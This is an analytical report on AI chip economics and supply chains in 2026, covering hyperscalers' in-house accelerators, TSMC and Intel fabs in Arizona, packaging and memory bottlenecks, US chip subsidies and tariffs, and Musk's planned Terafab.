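AI companies design their own chips mainly because of price. Nvidia sells a B200 for several times what it costs to make, and a company with its own design avoids that markup, although it has to pay its partner's markup. Google claims that an Ironwood chip costs it 44% less to own and run than the Nvidia equivalent. Microsoft claims that Maia 200 gives 30% more performance per dollar than the best hardware it already had. These are the companies' own comparisons, and they can choose the workload. Xie and colleagues provide some outside support, reporting that Trainium3 gave more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 in SemiAnalysis' benchmarks.

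The savings have to cover the cost of designing the chip, which is much the same whether the company makes a thousand or a million. The break-even number is

N = F ÷ s

where F is the cost of development and s is the saving on each chip compared with buying a GPU. If development cost $1 billion and each chip saved $10,000 (both figures are only illustrative), the company would need to use 100,000 chips before it gained anything. A six-month delay can also reduce s, because Nvidia may have released a better GPU in the meantime. This arithmetic favours the largest buyers and gives them a reason to sell to others, as Google has begun to do. It becomes more demanding if a company releases new chips faster, because each design then has less time to pay for itself. Google has shortened the TPU cycle to six months, according to Lin's *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months*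 (2026).

An in-house chip can save money even for a company that continues to buy from Nvidia, because the company can then credibly threaten to buy less. SemiAnalysis thinks TPUs' cost advantage is so strong that customers gain from adopting them "even before turning one on".

Supply is another motive. Demand for AI chips exceeds production, and a company with its own design doesn't have to wait for Nvidia to decide which customers to serve first, though it still has to wait for TSMC to make the chips. Garman said in December 2025 that Amazon was selling Trainium capacity as fast as production allowed, so Amazon's own chip was scarce too.

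Companies can also fit a chip to the work they do most. Meta designed MTIA for the models that rank posts and choose advertisements, according to Rijo's *Explaining MTIA* (2026). Maia 200 was Microsoft's first chip optimised specifically for inference, which means running trained models (Dighe and Levin, 2026, *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*).

Amazon's Trainium3SR divides inference between two chips. Trainium3 handles prefill, the stage in which the system processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. A second chip with fast built-in memory (SRAM) handles decode, the stage in which the system produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which depends mostly on memory speed. Amazon's Ergo model produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and a peak of 2,200 with the second chip, according to Dotson's *AWS unveils Trainium3SR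 to bring faster inference* (2026). Few customers can use the system yet.

### Setbacks

Fitting a chip to a workload is risky, because a design takes years to reach a data centre and the workload may change first. Microsoft introduced Maia 100 in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. According to Tom's Hardware, the chip was reportedly designed more for image processing than for generative AI, and it never ran Microsoft's commercial AI services on a large scale. Maia 200 arrived about six months late. OpenAI had asked for design changes that made simulations of the chip unstable, and members of the chip team had left.

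In August 2025, Tesla shut down Dojo, its project to train its driving software on a chip called D1, and disbanded the team. The D1 had 50 billion transistors and 354 cores in an unusual layout. The lead architect left, and about 20 engineers founded their own company. Elon Musk said he had to close Dojo "once it became clear that all paths converged to AI6", a later Tesla chip. In the meantime, Tesla relies on Nvidia hardware for training.

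TSMC managed to make all three chips. The hard parts were choosing the right design, finishing it on time and keeping the engineers, rather than manufacturing. A working chip, even one with excellent specifications, is therefore not enough to show that a company has a useful programme. Stronger evidence would be a large number of chips running paid workloads, which Google and Amazon have and Microsoft has yet to show.

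### How much of the world's computing power is in-house

Google owned the equivalent of around 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs provided roughly three quarters of that, or almost 4 million H100-equivalents (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). They therefore made up about a fifth of the world total. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle still got most of their computing power from Nvidia chips.

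These estimates are by owner, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a TPU that Anthropic rents in Google's cloud as Google's. The data leave out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design, though Epoch AI says those two companies produce far fewer than Google and Amazon.

TPU production has grown quickly since then. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter and twice the computing power. The average rose from about 2.1 H100-equivalents per chip to 2.5. Ironwood is rated at only 2.3, so unless rounding explains the gap, some of the chips must have been eighth-generation TPUs, which fits Broadcom's account.

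Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of all AI server shipments in 2026, the highest share since 2023. Its similarity to Google's quarter of world computing power is a coincidence. Google's share includes all the computing power it had accumulated by the end of 2025, including its Nvidia GPUs, while the forecast covers only servers shipped in one year, with custom chips from any company.

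A server count also doesn't measure computing power. Suppose every server held eight chips and all the GPUs were B200s. The 27.8% of servers with custom chips would then provide 28% of the computing power if those chips were all Ironwoods, but only 10% if they were all Amazon's older Trainium2. Real servers hold different numbers of chips, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

How Google compares with Nvidia depends heavily on the unit. Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia in 2026 averages almost 1.5 million chips a quarter, and Google's 800,000 TPUs equal more than half of that. In H100-equivalents, they equal only about a third (2 million against 5.75 million), because the average Nvidia chip is more powerful. Custom chips would look smaller still by revenue, because Nvidia's customers pay a much larger markup.

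The server forecast may also now be too low. It was based on shipments growing by 44.6% for custom chips and 16.1% for GPUs in 2026, but TPU shipments grew by more than 44.6% in the third quarter alone.

### Does in-house mean independent?

All five companies still rely partly on Nvidia. According to Haranas, Garman told Amazon's customers in December 2026 that the company had built the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add 2 million more over the next two years, twice the number of Trainium chips it had deployed by the end of 2025. Amazon is also designing Trainium4 to work with NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for connecting chips, so that customers can combine Trainium and Nvidia chips. Meta, which trains its most advanced models on Nvidia chips, agreed in February 2026 to buy "millions" of them, reportedly for tens of billions of dollars. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya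 Nadella, has said the company will keep buying from both Nvidia and AMD. Even Google had non-TPU chips with the computing power of about a million H100s.

In-house chips make their owners less dependent on Nvidia. Google could probably continue most of its AI work if Nvidia stopped selling it GPUs, and no other large AI company could do this so easily. Companies with in-house chips still depend on TSMC and the makers of high-bandwidth memory, because these chips need the same kinds of wafers, packaging and memory as GPUs.

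Packaging is the clearest case. TSMC planned to increase its CoWoS capacity from about 70,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 120,000 or more in 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports how customers have divided it up:

| Customer | CoWoS wafers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 595,000 | 60% |
| Broadcom | about 150,000 | 15% |
| AMD | about 105,000 | 11% |
| Everyone else | roughly 140,000 | 14% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other three. These are reported figures, not TSMC's own. If they are right, Nvidia has four times the capacity of Broadcom, which must serve Google, Meta, OpenAI and several other customers from its share. Amazon's and Microsoft's chips presumably come mostly from the remaining 14%.

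By a rough calculation, Broadcom's share is tight. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. If a TPU package takes up 2,500 square millimetres, a wafer yields at most 28 packages, and fewer in practice because rectangles don't fill a circle. At the third-quarter rate of 800,000 a quarter, TPUs would need at least 114,000 of Broadcom's 150,000 wafers a year. The package size is an assumption, and a smaller package would leave more room. But if it is about right, OpenAI's chip competes for capacity with Google's TPU as well as with Nvidia's GPUs.

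In-house chips don't economise on memory either. The next table divides each chip's HBM by its rating in H100-equivalents, using unrounded values.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | HBM (GB) | HBM per H100-equivalent (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2.3 | 180 | 79 |
| Google Ironwood | 2.3 | 192 | 82 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 2.5 | 216 | 85 |
| Meta MTIA 400 | 3.0 | 288 | 95 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 1.3 | 144 | 113 |

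All four in-house chips use more memory than the B200 for the same rated computing power. The extra memory helps with inference, but a company that replaces B200s with any of these chips, at equal computing power, needs more HBM from the same three suppliers. A chip like the one Amazon has added to Trainium3 could reduce the need for HBM during decoding, but its built-in SRAM takes up space on the logic die and so uses more wafer area.

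When packaging or memory is the bottleneck, an in-house chip mostly changes who gets the supply. Each CoWoS wafer that goes to Broadcom for Google's TPUs is one that Nvidia can't use. This may be what Google wants, but it adds little to the world's total computing power unless the TPU makes better use of the wafer.

Because in-house chips and Nvidia's GPUs share suppliers, in-house chips also offer little protection against some of the worst disruptions. Google could turn to its TPUs if Nvidia raised its prices or favoured other customers, but an earthquake or blockade that stopped TSMC's plants in Taiwan would reduce the supply of both TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Google could not quickly move the TPU to another foundry, and its reported packaging order with Intel would replace only one of the steps that TSMC performs.

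## AI chips made in the United States: wafers, packaging and memory

TSMC makes some of its advanced wafers in Phoenix, Arizona, including dies for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Intel runs its own newer process elsewhere in the Phoenix area. Neither site yet produces finished AI chips like Blackwell, because no plant in the United States offers TSMC's CoWoS packaging or makes high-bandwidth memory.

### Blackwell wafers in Phoenix

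In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC unveiled the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's Phoenix fab, and Jensen Huang called it a "historic moment" (White, 2025, *Nvidia's First U.S.-Made Blackwell Wafer Marks a Milestone in AI Manufacturing*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* reports that the fab has since moved to volume production of Blackwell dies on 4NP, TSMC's custom 4nm process for Nvidia. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026), citing Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, reports that the fab also made some of the first dies for the GB300, a newer Blackwell product, in July 2026.

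None of these reports gives the number of Blackwell wafers or working dies, and the evidence on yield is indirect. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* puts the fab's yields on a par with those in Taiwan, though a city government has no obvious way to check this. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab was contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026, which would be surprising if its yields were poor.

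Nvidia shares the fab with other customers. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that Apple says it will get more than 100 million chips from Phoenix in 2026, for products such as iPhones, iPads and watches. If these chips averaged one square centimetre and each wafer gave about 600 good ones, Apple would need roughly 14,000 wafers a month. At half that size, it would need about 7,000. Both sizes are guesses, but they suggest that phones and tablets take up a large part of TSMC's only working fab in Arizona.

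### How far Arizona is behind Taiwan

Arizona's 4nm process is still commercially important. TSMC counts it in its 5nm family, which brought in 33% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The 3nm family brought in 30%, and the 2nm process, then new, brought in 3%. The 2nm share has probably grown since. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall in the company's gross margin to rising 2nm shipments.

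TSMC makes its 2nm chips in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan, so its Arizona fabs are two process generations behind in December 2026. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog post, puts 2nm capacity at around 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 but cites other estimates as high as 140,000.

| TSMC process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona | Examples of chips |
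|---|---|---|---|
| N4 (4nm) | By 2022 | Late 2024 | Nvidia's Blackwell |
| N3 (3nm) | 2023 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) | Nvidia's Rubin, Google's Ironwood, Amazon's Trainium3 |
| N2 (2nm) | Growing quickly in 2026 | By the end of the decade (target) | AMD's latest server processors |
| A14 | 2028 (target) | No date | Future AMD products |

The gap began to matter more for AI chips in 2026, when Nvidia moved from Blackwell to Rubin. TSMC can't make Rubin, the latest TPUs or Trainium3 in Phoenix until its 3nm fab there opens. It finished the building in 2025. In October 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said workers were installing the equipment and volume production would start in the third quarter of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the company's third-quarter earnings call. NIST, the US agency that houses the CHIPS Act programme, had given a later date, 2028, when it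 announced TSMC's grant.

The third Phoenix fab will make 2nm chips and A16, a further refinement. TSMC's public target is the end of the decade, but Chen reports that equipment will start arriving in September 2027. If the fab then takes about as long to start up as the 3nm one, it could be in production in the second half of 2028. Saleem also gives 2028 for these processes. On any of these dates, Arizona would be at least two years behind Taiwan on 2nm.

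Construction of a fifth fab began on 4 December 2026, with no production date. On the same day, AMD (2026) announced plans to make its newest EPYC server processors on the 2nm process in Arizona, and later products on A14. AMD has already tested and validated the previous EPYC generation in Phoenix. EPYC processors are central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run alongside GPUs, so they don't count as AI accelerators. AI data centres still need them, and TSMC says that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are increasing demand for CPUs.

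TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) puts construction costs for the American fabs at four to five times those in Taiwan. The effect on wafer prices must be much smaller, because much of a fab's cost is equipment, which costs about the same anywhere. TSMC expects its growing overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later. The margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026.

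Nvidia can easily afford more expensive wafers. At the mature yield in the earlier example, the two dies in a Blackwell GPU cost about $870. If Arizona wafers cost 50% more, the dies would cost an extra $435, or about 1.1% to 1.5% of the $30,000 to $40,000 that Huang quoted for the chip.

### Intel's 18A process

Intel's newest process is called 18A, for 18 angstroms or 1.8 nanometres, but like TSMC's labels, this is a product name. It competes with TSMC's 2nm process. The main site for 18A, Fab 52 in Arizona, became fully operational in October 2025. Intel is an American company, so the fab is domestic in both location and ownership.

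An Intel executive said in December 2025 that Fab 52 could start more than 10,000 wafers a week, or about 43,000 a month, according to Tom's Hardware. Actual production appears to be much lower. *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a figure of up to 15,000 wafers a month "at both sites" where Intel runs 18A, which could mean 15,000 at each site or 15,000 in total. DonanımHaber's Turkish report, *Intel'in 18A üretim sürecinde kritik sorun çözüldü*, takes it to mean 30,000 in total. Even on that higher reading, Fab 52 was using only about a third of its stated capacity in July 2026.

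Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in November 2026 that the yield of 18A was "now at 70%". According to Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, Tan didn't say which measure of yield he meant. The figure's meaning depends heavily on die size. By the simple yield formula, a 70% yield on a die of one square centimetre, a plausible size for a laptop processor, implies about 0.36 fatal defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, a Blackwell-sized die of 8 square centimetres would have a yield of only 6%. If Tan's 70% referred to a die that large, the defect density would be about 0.045 per square centimetre, which is excellent. Real yields would be less extreme, but nobody can tell from the 70% alone whether 18A is ready for large AI dies.

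In July, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) reported market rumours of an 85% yield and of orders from AMD, Nvidia and OpenAI. Tan gave a lower figure four months later, which makes the 85% doubtful unless the two figures measure different things. The orders remain unconfirmed.

Intel now has one outside customer for the process, which Tan announced on 18 November 2026 without naming the company. Intel has not disclosed the size of the order. An Intel executive said the customer will use 18A-P, a variant that entered risk production (early manufacturing before the process is fully proven) in June. The only known products on 18A so far are Intel's own CPUs, such as Panther Lake for laptops and Clearwater Forest for servers. Fab 52 shows that the United States can make very advanced wafers, but there is no public evidence that the fab makes AI accelerators in volume.

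### From an Arizona wafer to a finished GPU

A Blackwell wafer leaves TSMC's Phoenix fab with its circuits complete and travels roughly 7,000 miles to Taiwan, where TSMC cuts it into dies and packages them with HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's American operations send all their chips to Taiwan for packaging. Saleem says the same of the GB300 dies that the Phoenix fab made in July 2026.

The HBM also comes from abroad, since no plant in the United States makes or packages it. Even Micron, the only American supplier, makes its HBM in Taiwan and Japan. The substrates under the finished package come mainly from Japan and Taiwan. After packaging and testing, the GPU may return to the United States or go to another country for assembly into a server.

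This was still the position in early December 2026. TSMC had only begun early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant, GeekRadar reports.

Flying the dies to Taiwan for packaging adds little to their cost, because they are light and valuable, and the few days in transit are short compared with the weeks that packaging and testing take. If Taiwan were cut off, the Phoenix fab could keep making Blackwell dies for as long as its own supplies lasted, but they would go unpackaged. The fab therefore protects Nvidia against the loss of a wafer fab in Taiwan, but does little for it if the packaging plants there close too.

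### The plants that are meant to close the gap

Three companies are building packaging plants in the United States that could do the missing work, and Intel already has one.

| Plant | Work | Cost | Progress | Planned production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | Packaging and testing | $7 billion, in two phases | Broke ground October 2025; first factory due mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
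| TSMC, Phoenix, Arizona | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Part of TSMC's $265 billion | Early construction began in 2026 | Before 2029 |
| SK Hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | HBM packaging | $3.87 billion | Initial work began April 2026 | Second half of 2028 |
| Intel, New Mexico | Foveros, a 3D stacking method | Existing plant | Operating | Google's TPUs, reportedly in 2028 |

Amkor's plant is the nearest to completion of the three. Apple and Nvidia have signed up as its lead customers, and in June 2026 TSMC agreed to buy packaging and testing services from Amkor for ten years. TSMC could therefore have some Arizona wafers packaged in the state before its own packaging plant opens. The date for that plant is not firm. *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* reported in April that Kevin Zhang, a TSMC executive, said CoWoS would be available in Arizona before 2029 and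 added, "that's still our goal".

SK Hynix's Indiana plant will stack and package memory dies but not fabricate them, as the company makes its DRAM in South Korea and China. HBM from Indiana would therefore be American only in its stacking and packaging, much like an Nvidia GPU fabricated in Taiwan and packaged in Arizona.

An AI chip with American logic dies, packaging and HBM assembly can't be made until all of these plants are open, which under current plans will be the second half of 2028 at the earliest. Tom's Hardware expects the first such chips around 2028 to 2029. By then Nvidia will have stopped selling Blackwell, and probably the first Rubin chips too, so a Blackwell GPU made entirely in the United States will probably never exist. When the first Phoenix wafer appeared in October 2025, analysts thought such GPUs were at least one or two years from large-scale deployment, according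 to White.

Intel could package chips in the United States sooner for some customers. Its New Mexico plant is the only one in the country that does advanced packaging on a large scale, and Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Google would take almost a year to produce that many. In November 2026, Microsoft said it would use Intel's EMIB packaging method for its chips. *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) describes Microsoft as the first company to commit to the technology publicly. Neither company has said which chip will use it or when production will start.

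If Intel packages the TPUs in New Mexico, some of them could be fabricated in Taiwan and packaged in the United States, the reverse of today's Blackwell dies. But Intel also packages chips in Malaysia, so an order with Intel doesn't guarantee American packaging. Nvidia would find it harder to switch to Intel, because Blackwell's dies and package were designed for TSMC's CoWoS-L and Intel is not on Nvidia's list of manufacturing partners.

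TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan than in Arizona. Two packaging plants in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, began mass production in June 2026, and TSMC will add three more there, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*. In all, TSMC is building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years. The American packaging plants will make an all-American route possible, but most AI chips could still go through Taiwan.

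### What Nvidia's $500 billion includes

Nvidia says it plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. Its partners include TSMC, Amkor, the server makers Foxconn and Wistron, and the optical parts suppliers Corning and Coherent. The figure refers to the value of what the factories produce, not the money invested in them. Tom's Hardware attributes most of it to the assembly of trays, racks and complete systems.

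Foxconn's plant in Houston and Wistron's in Fort Worth will assemble systems from GPUs that come from Taiwan in finished packages. A rack from Houston would presumably count towards the $500 billion at its full value, even if TSMC had printed every GPU in Taiwan. The total therefore can't show how much of the silicon is American. To find the amount of production that takes place in the United States, one would have to subtract the value of all imported parts:

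domestic value added = value of the finished system − value of imported parts

The B200's two logic dies cost about $870, less than 3% of the chip's price. Making them in Arizona instead of Taiwan therefore shifts very little of the chip's value to the United States, although they are among the hardest parts to replace. About four fifths of the price is Nvidia's markup, which pays for its research, software and profit. Nvidia, an American company, receives this money wherever the chip is made.

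The $500 billion figure can be accurate as a plan for the output of American assembly plants and still be almost no guide to domestic chipmaking. The plants still matter, because servers are heavy, complex products and the United States needs somewhere to assemble them. But the supply of packaged GPUs limits what the plants can make. If that supply stopped, neither the assembly lines in Houston nor the dies made in Phoenix would be of use.

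Nvidia also cites an estimate by Public First, a consultancy, that demand for its AI products will add $485 billion to US economic output in 2026. Unlike the earlier figure, this estimate covers a single year and includes wider economic activity, so neither figure supports the other.

### Grants, tax credits, tariffs and shares

American chip policy has mostly favoured wafer fabs. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) puts the budget of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 at $59 billion, with two thirds going to grants and loan guarantees for foundries. TSMC's award was $6.6 billion, according to Manufacturing Dive. That was about 10% of the $65 billion the company then planned to spend in Arizona, and it is 2.5% of the $265 billion planned now. Amkor is to receive roughly $400 million for its packaging plant.

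The government has since begun to pay more attention to packaging and memory. In July 2026 it announced letters of intent worth $874 million for seven companies. Kepler could receive up to $245 million for new kinds of AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for equipment to stack and connect chips. Cytera welcomes the change, arguing that the United States will never be self-sufficient in chips and should strengthen its position at critical bottlenecks. This approach seems to address the problem in Arizona better than another wafer subsidy would. But none of the money will put HBM on Blackwell GPUs, and much of it is for technology still in development. The total is also only 1.5% of the original CHIPS budget, and the letters of intent are not yet awards.

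For most projects, the Section 48D tax credit is worth more than a grant. It covers part of what a company spends on an advanced chip factory, and Congress raised it to 35% in July 2025. If all of Amkor's $7 billion qualified, the credit would be worth $2.45 billion, about six times its grant. The actual amount will be smaller because some costs don't qualify.

A project has to begin construction by 31 December 2026 to get the credit, unless Congress extends it. Tom's Hardware notes that Amkor, SK Hynix and Coherent all started work in time. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Phoenix fab 27 days before the deadline. The company has not linked the two dates, but the credit gives any company a strong reason to start early, and an early start isn't evidence that a factory will open early.

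In August 2025 Intel announced that the Trump administration would buy 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, paid largely with CHIPS Act grants that Intel had been awarded but had not yet received. The deal did not bring Intel any outside customers for 18A, and the first came fifteen months later.

Tariffs are meant to encourage domestic production by making imports more expensive. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips but exempted chips for data centres in the United States. The exemption covers most of the chips that American AI companies import, so at that point the tariff gave them little reason to prefer chips made in Arizona. A broader tariff would complicate the government's own plans, because even a die made in Phoenix has to come back from Taiwan as an import.

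The trade agreement with Taiwan, announced the same month, provides for $250 billion in direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring other parts of the chip supply chain to the United States, according to NIST. In return, Taiwanese companies that build American fabs can import a limited quantity of chips free of any chip tariffs. NIST attributes TSMC's extra $100 billion, announced in July 2026, to this agreement, while Wei cited strong demand from American customers. Both may have played a part.

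TSMC's planned investment in Arizona had reached $65 billion after earlier increases. The company added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, for a total of $265 billion. At the ceremony for the fifth fab on 4 December, Wei mentioned the additional $100 billion again, and Trump announced a new total of $365 billion. TSMC told Reuters that its investment "remains US$265 billion", but a White House official stood by the higher figure, according to KSEV Radio's *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). TSMC is the better source because it has to spend the money, so the extra $100 billion appears to be the July announcement counted twice.

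Even the $265 billion is a plan with no fixed timetable. It covers 12 fabs and packaging plants, and one fab is in volume production. Wei said in July that the schedule for the rest "will depend on the market situation".

### Testing a claim from January 2026

Observer-Reporter's *The Great Re-Shoring* (2026), a syndicated article dated 28 January, falsely claimed that AI start-ups could already buy "Sovereign AI" capacity, meaning "chips manufactured entirely on U.S. soil". It based this claim on a real achievement, the new TSMC and Intel fabs in Arizona.

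The claim was wrong about Nvidia's GPUs in at least two ways. TSMC was sending its Arizona wafers to Taiwan for packaging, and all the HBM came from Asia. Amkor had broken ground in Peoria only three months earlier. The article also undermines the claim by later stating that assembly and packaging of American chips still largely take place in Malaysia, Vietnam and Taiwan.

Intel makes 18A wafers in Arizona and has advanced packaging in New Mexico, which could support the claim. But its 18A products were CPUs, and the article was about offering AI capacity to start-ups. A specialised AI chip with its memory on the logic die could avoid HBM, and with a simple package it could also avoid CoWoS, but it would be a different kind of product from the GPUs on which the article's argument rests.

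Calling the chips "sovereign" would have been wrong even if every factory had been in place, because TSMC, which owns the Phoenix fab, is Taiwanese, and both that fab and Fab 52 depend on Dutch lithography machines. In January 2026, a customer could truthfully have said only that an American company had designed its GPU and that some of the dies might have come from Arizona.

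## Chip factories planned by AI companies themselves

The strongest kind of in-house claim an AI company can make is that it will make chips in its own factory, or fab. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sought money for something like this in 2023 and 2024. GZERO Media's *Sam Altman's chip ambitions* reports that he wanted to build a worldwide network of fabs, code-named Tigris, and was in talks with Japan's SoftBank and the UAE's G42. OpenAI still owns no fab, and TSMC makes its first chip.

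Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX plan to build a chip plant called Terafab in Grimes County, Texas. SpaceX now includes Musk's AI company, xAI, so an AI developer would own the factory that makes its chips. By early December 2026, Terafab had land, a director and a deal to use Intel's technology, but there was no public evidence that it had made any wafers.

### Which chips Terafab would make

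Musk told Tesla's investors in January 2026 that the company had to build a fab to avoid a probable shortage of chips "in three or four years". According to Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla Needs to Build Its Own Factory to Make Chips* (2026), he wanted the fab to make logic and memory chips and package them, all in the United States. SpaceX's subsidiary Terafab AI later applied to Texas for tax relief. Its *Project Description* adds chip design and photomasks, and argues that having everything on one site would let engineers produce and improve chips faster.

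Terafab would make chips to run AI models inside Tesla's Optimus robots and Cybercab self-driving taxis, and more powerful processors for data centres that SpaceX wants to put in orbit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. Neither is an obvious replacement for the GPUs in today's data centres. The plant would serve only Musk's companies, so no outside foundry would have a record of its output.

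Terafab's name refers to the goal of producing a terawatt of computing capacity a year, or enough chips to draw a trillion watts. A B200 draws about a kilowatt, so a terawatt would be about a billion B200s, 170 times as many chips as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Even with perfect yield, a wafer holds enough dies for about 30 B200s, so making a billion a year would take 2.8 million wafers a month. The lowest estimates of TSMC's 2nm capacity at the end of 2026 are around 90,000 wafers a month. Tesla and SpaceX haven't said when they expect to need a terawatt a year, and Terafab's first phase could succeed without coming close to that output.

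### $16.8 billion or $119 billion

*Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) gives a cost of more than $16.8 billion for Terafab's first phase and a size of 100 million square feet. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) notes that this is over five times the floor space of the world's largest building, a complex in Chengdu, China. But Tom's Hardware attributes the 100 million square feet to the completed campus, not the first phase. Spread over the whole campus, $16.8 billion would be $168 per square foot, far too little for a fab full of chipmaking machines. TSMC's earlier $65 billion plan for Phoenix covered three fabs, or about $22 billion each, so Terafab's first phase is closer in scale to one large fab.

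Cost estimates for Musk's planned chip factories grew quickly in the spring of 2026. His first plan, in March, was for two fabs in Austin, according to Manufacturing Dive (2026). *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter by capefearadvisors, gives the reported cost as about $20 billion in March and $25 billion in April. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX files for $55 billion semiconductor fab in rural Texas* reports that in May, SpaceX asked Grimes County for a tax abatement on a project that would cost $55 billion in its initial phases and up to $119 billion in full.

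The $119 billion is an upper estimate for up to four phases, and Terafab AI told Texas that it would decide whether to build each new phase only after finishing the previous one. SpaceX gave these figures while asking for tax relief, so it had a reason to make the project sound large.

SpaceX has committed to much less. Its June agreement with Grimes County requires it to invest at least $5 billion by the end of 2030, and capefearadvisors notes that $4.5 billion, less than 4% of $119 billion, would be enough to avoid a breach. SpaceX can also leave on 30 days' notice. Leaving in the summer of 2026 would have cost it about $10 million, but the cost rises as it builds because it would have to repay up to three years of abated taxes.

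### What Intel has agreed to

Intel joined Terafab in April 2026, contributing its manufacturing process and packaging expertise, according to The Next Web (2026). Later that month, Musk said the fab would use 14A, the successor to Intel's 18A process. He said 14A was "not yet totally complete" but that he expected it to be ready by the time Terafab grew, as Wccftech's *Intel 14A Wins Over Elon Musk* reports. When asked who would fund, build and run the project, he said they were "still working out the details" (Semicon Alpha).

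The legal documents from that period are more cautious. SpaceX's prospectus, published before its June share sale, warned that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project. Terafab AI's application names Tesla, SpaceX and xAI as the project's leaders and leaves Intel out.

In October, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, confirmed that Intel was licensing 14A to Terafab and that Musk's team would build and run the plant, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). Tan's confirmation is better evidence than Musk's own statements because Intel owns the technology, but it isn't a published contract.

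HardverFokusz.hu also reports that Terafab was talking to TSMC, which would not license its process but might help build and maintain the plant in return for renting capacity there. Musk denied rumours that TSMC would take over Terafab and suggested that TSMC could "sublease" part of the cleanroom, the dust-free hall where a fab processes wafers (Shilov, 2026, *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*). Some of the wafers from Musk's in-house fab would then be TSMC's.

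### Progress by December 2026

| Kind of evidence | What has happened | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Intel confirmed the 14A licence in October | Terms, and when 14A will be ready |
| Filing | Terafab AI plans to build phase one between 2026 and 2028 | Whether it will keep to the plan |
| Hiring | Tesla hired a director for Terafab in June | Who else will run the fab |
| Equipment order | Terafab has reportedly begun ordering from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron | How many machines, and delivery dates |
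| Construction | Tesla broke ground on a research fab in Austin in April | Whether it can make working chips |
| Permit | SpaceX had filed permits in Grimes County by early December | How fast building will go |

The Austin research fab is a separate, smaller project on the site of Tesla's car factory. Manufacturing Today's *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (2026) reports that construction has started, and Particle News puts the cost at $3 billion. Musk has said Tesla ordered equipment for it. Engineers could use this fab to learn the process before the much larger plant opens.

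Work in Grimes County is at an earlier stage. KTRH published *Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston* (2026) in August. Almost four months later, *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reported that SpaceX had filed permits and that its construction window was opening. Both headlines use "breaks ground", which can evidently mean anything from a ceremony to the start of serious building.

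The slow start is consistent with SpaceX's plan. The site spans two school districts, and Terafab AI's *Description of Eligible Property* schedules first-phase investment in one of them at $123 million in 2026, $3.7 billion in 2027 and $6.5 billion in 2028. Only about 1% of that three-year total was due in 2026, so a nearly empty site in December 2026 is weak evidence either way, and spending in 2027 will be a much better test.

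### What a new chipmaker needs

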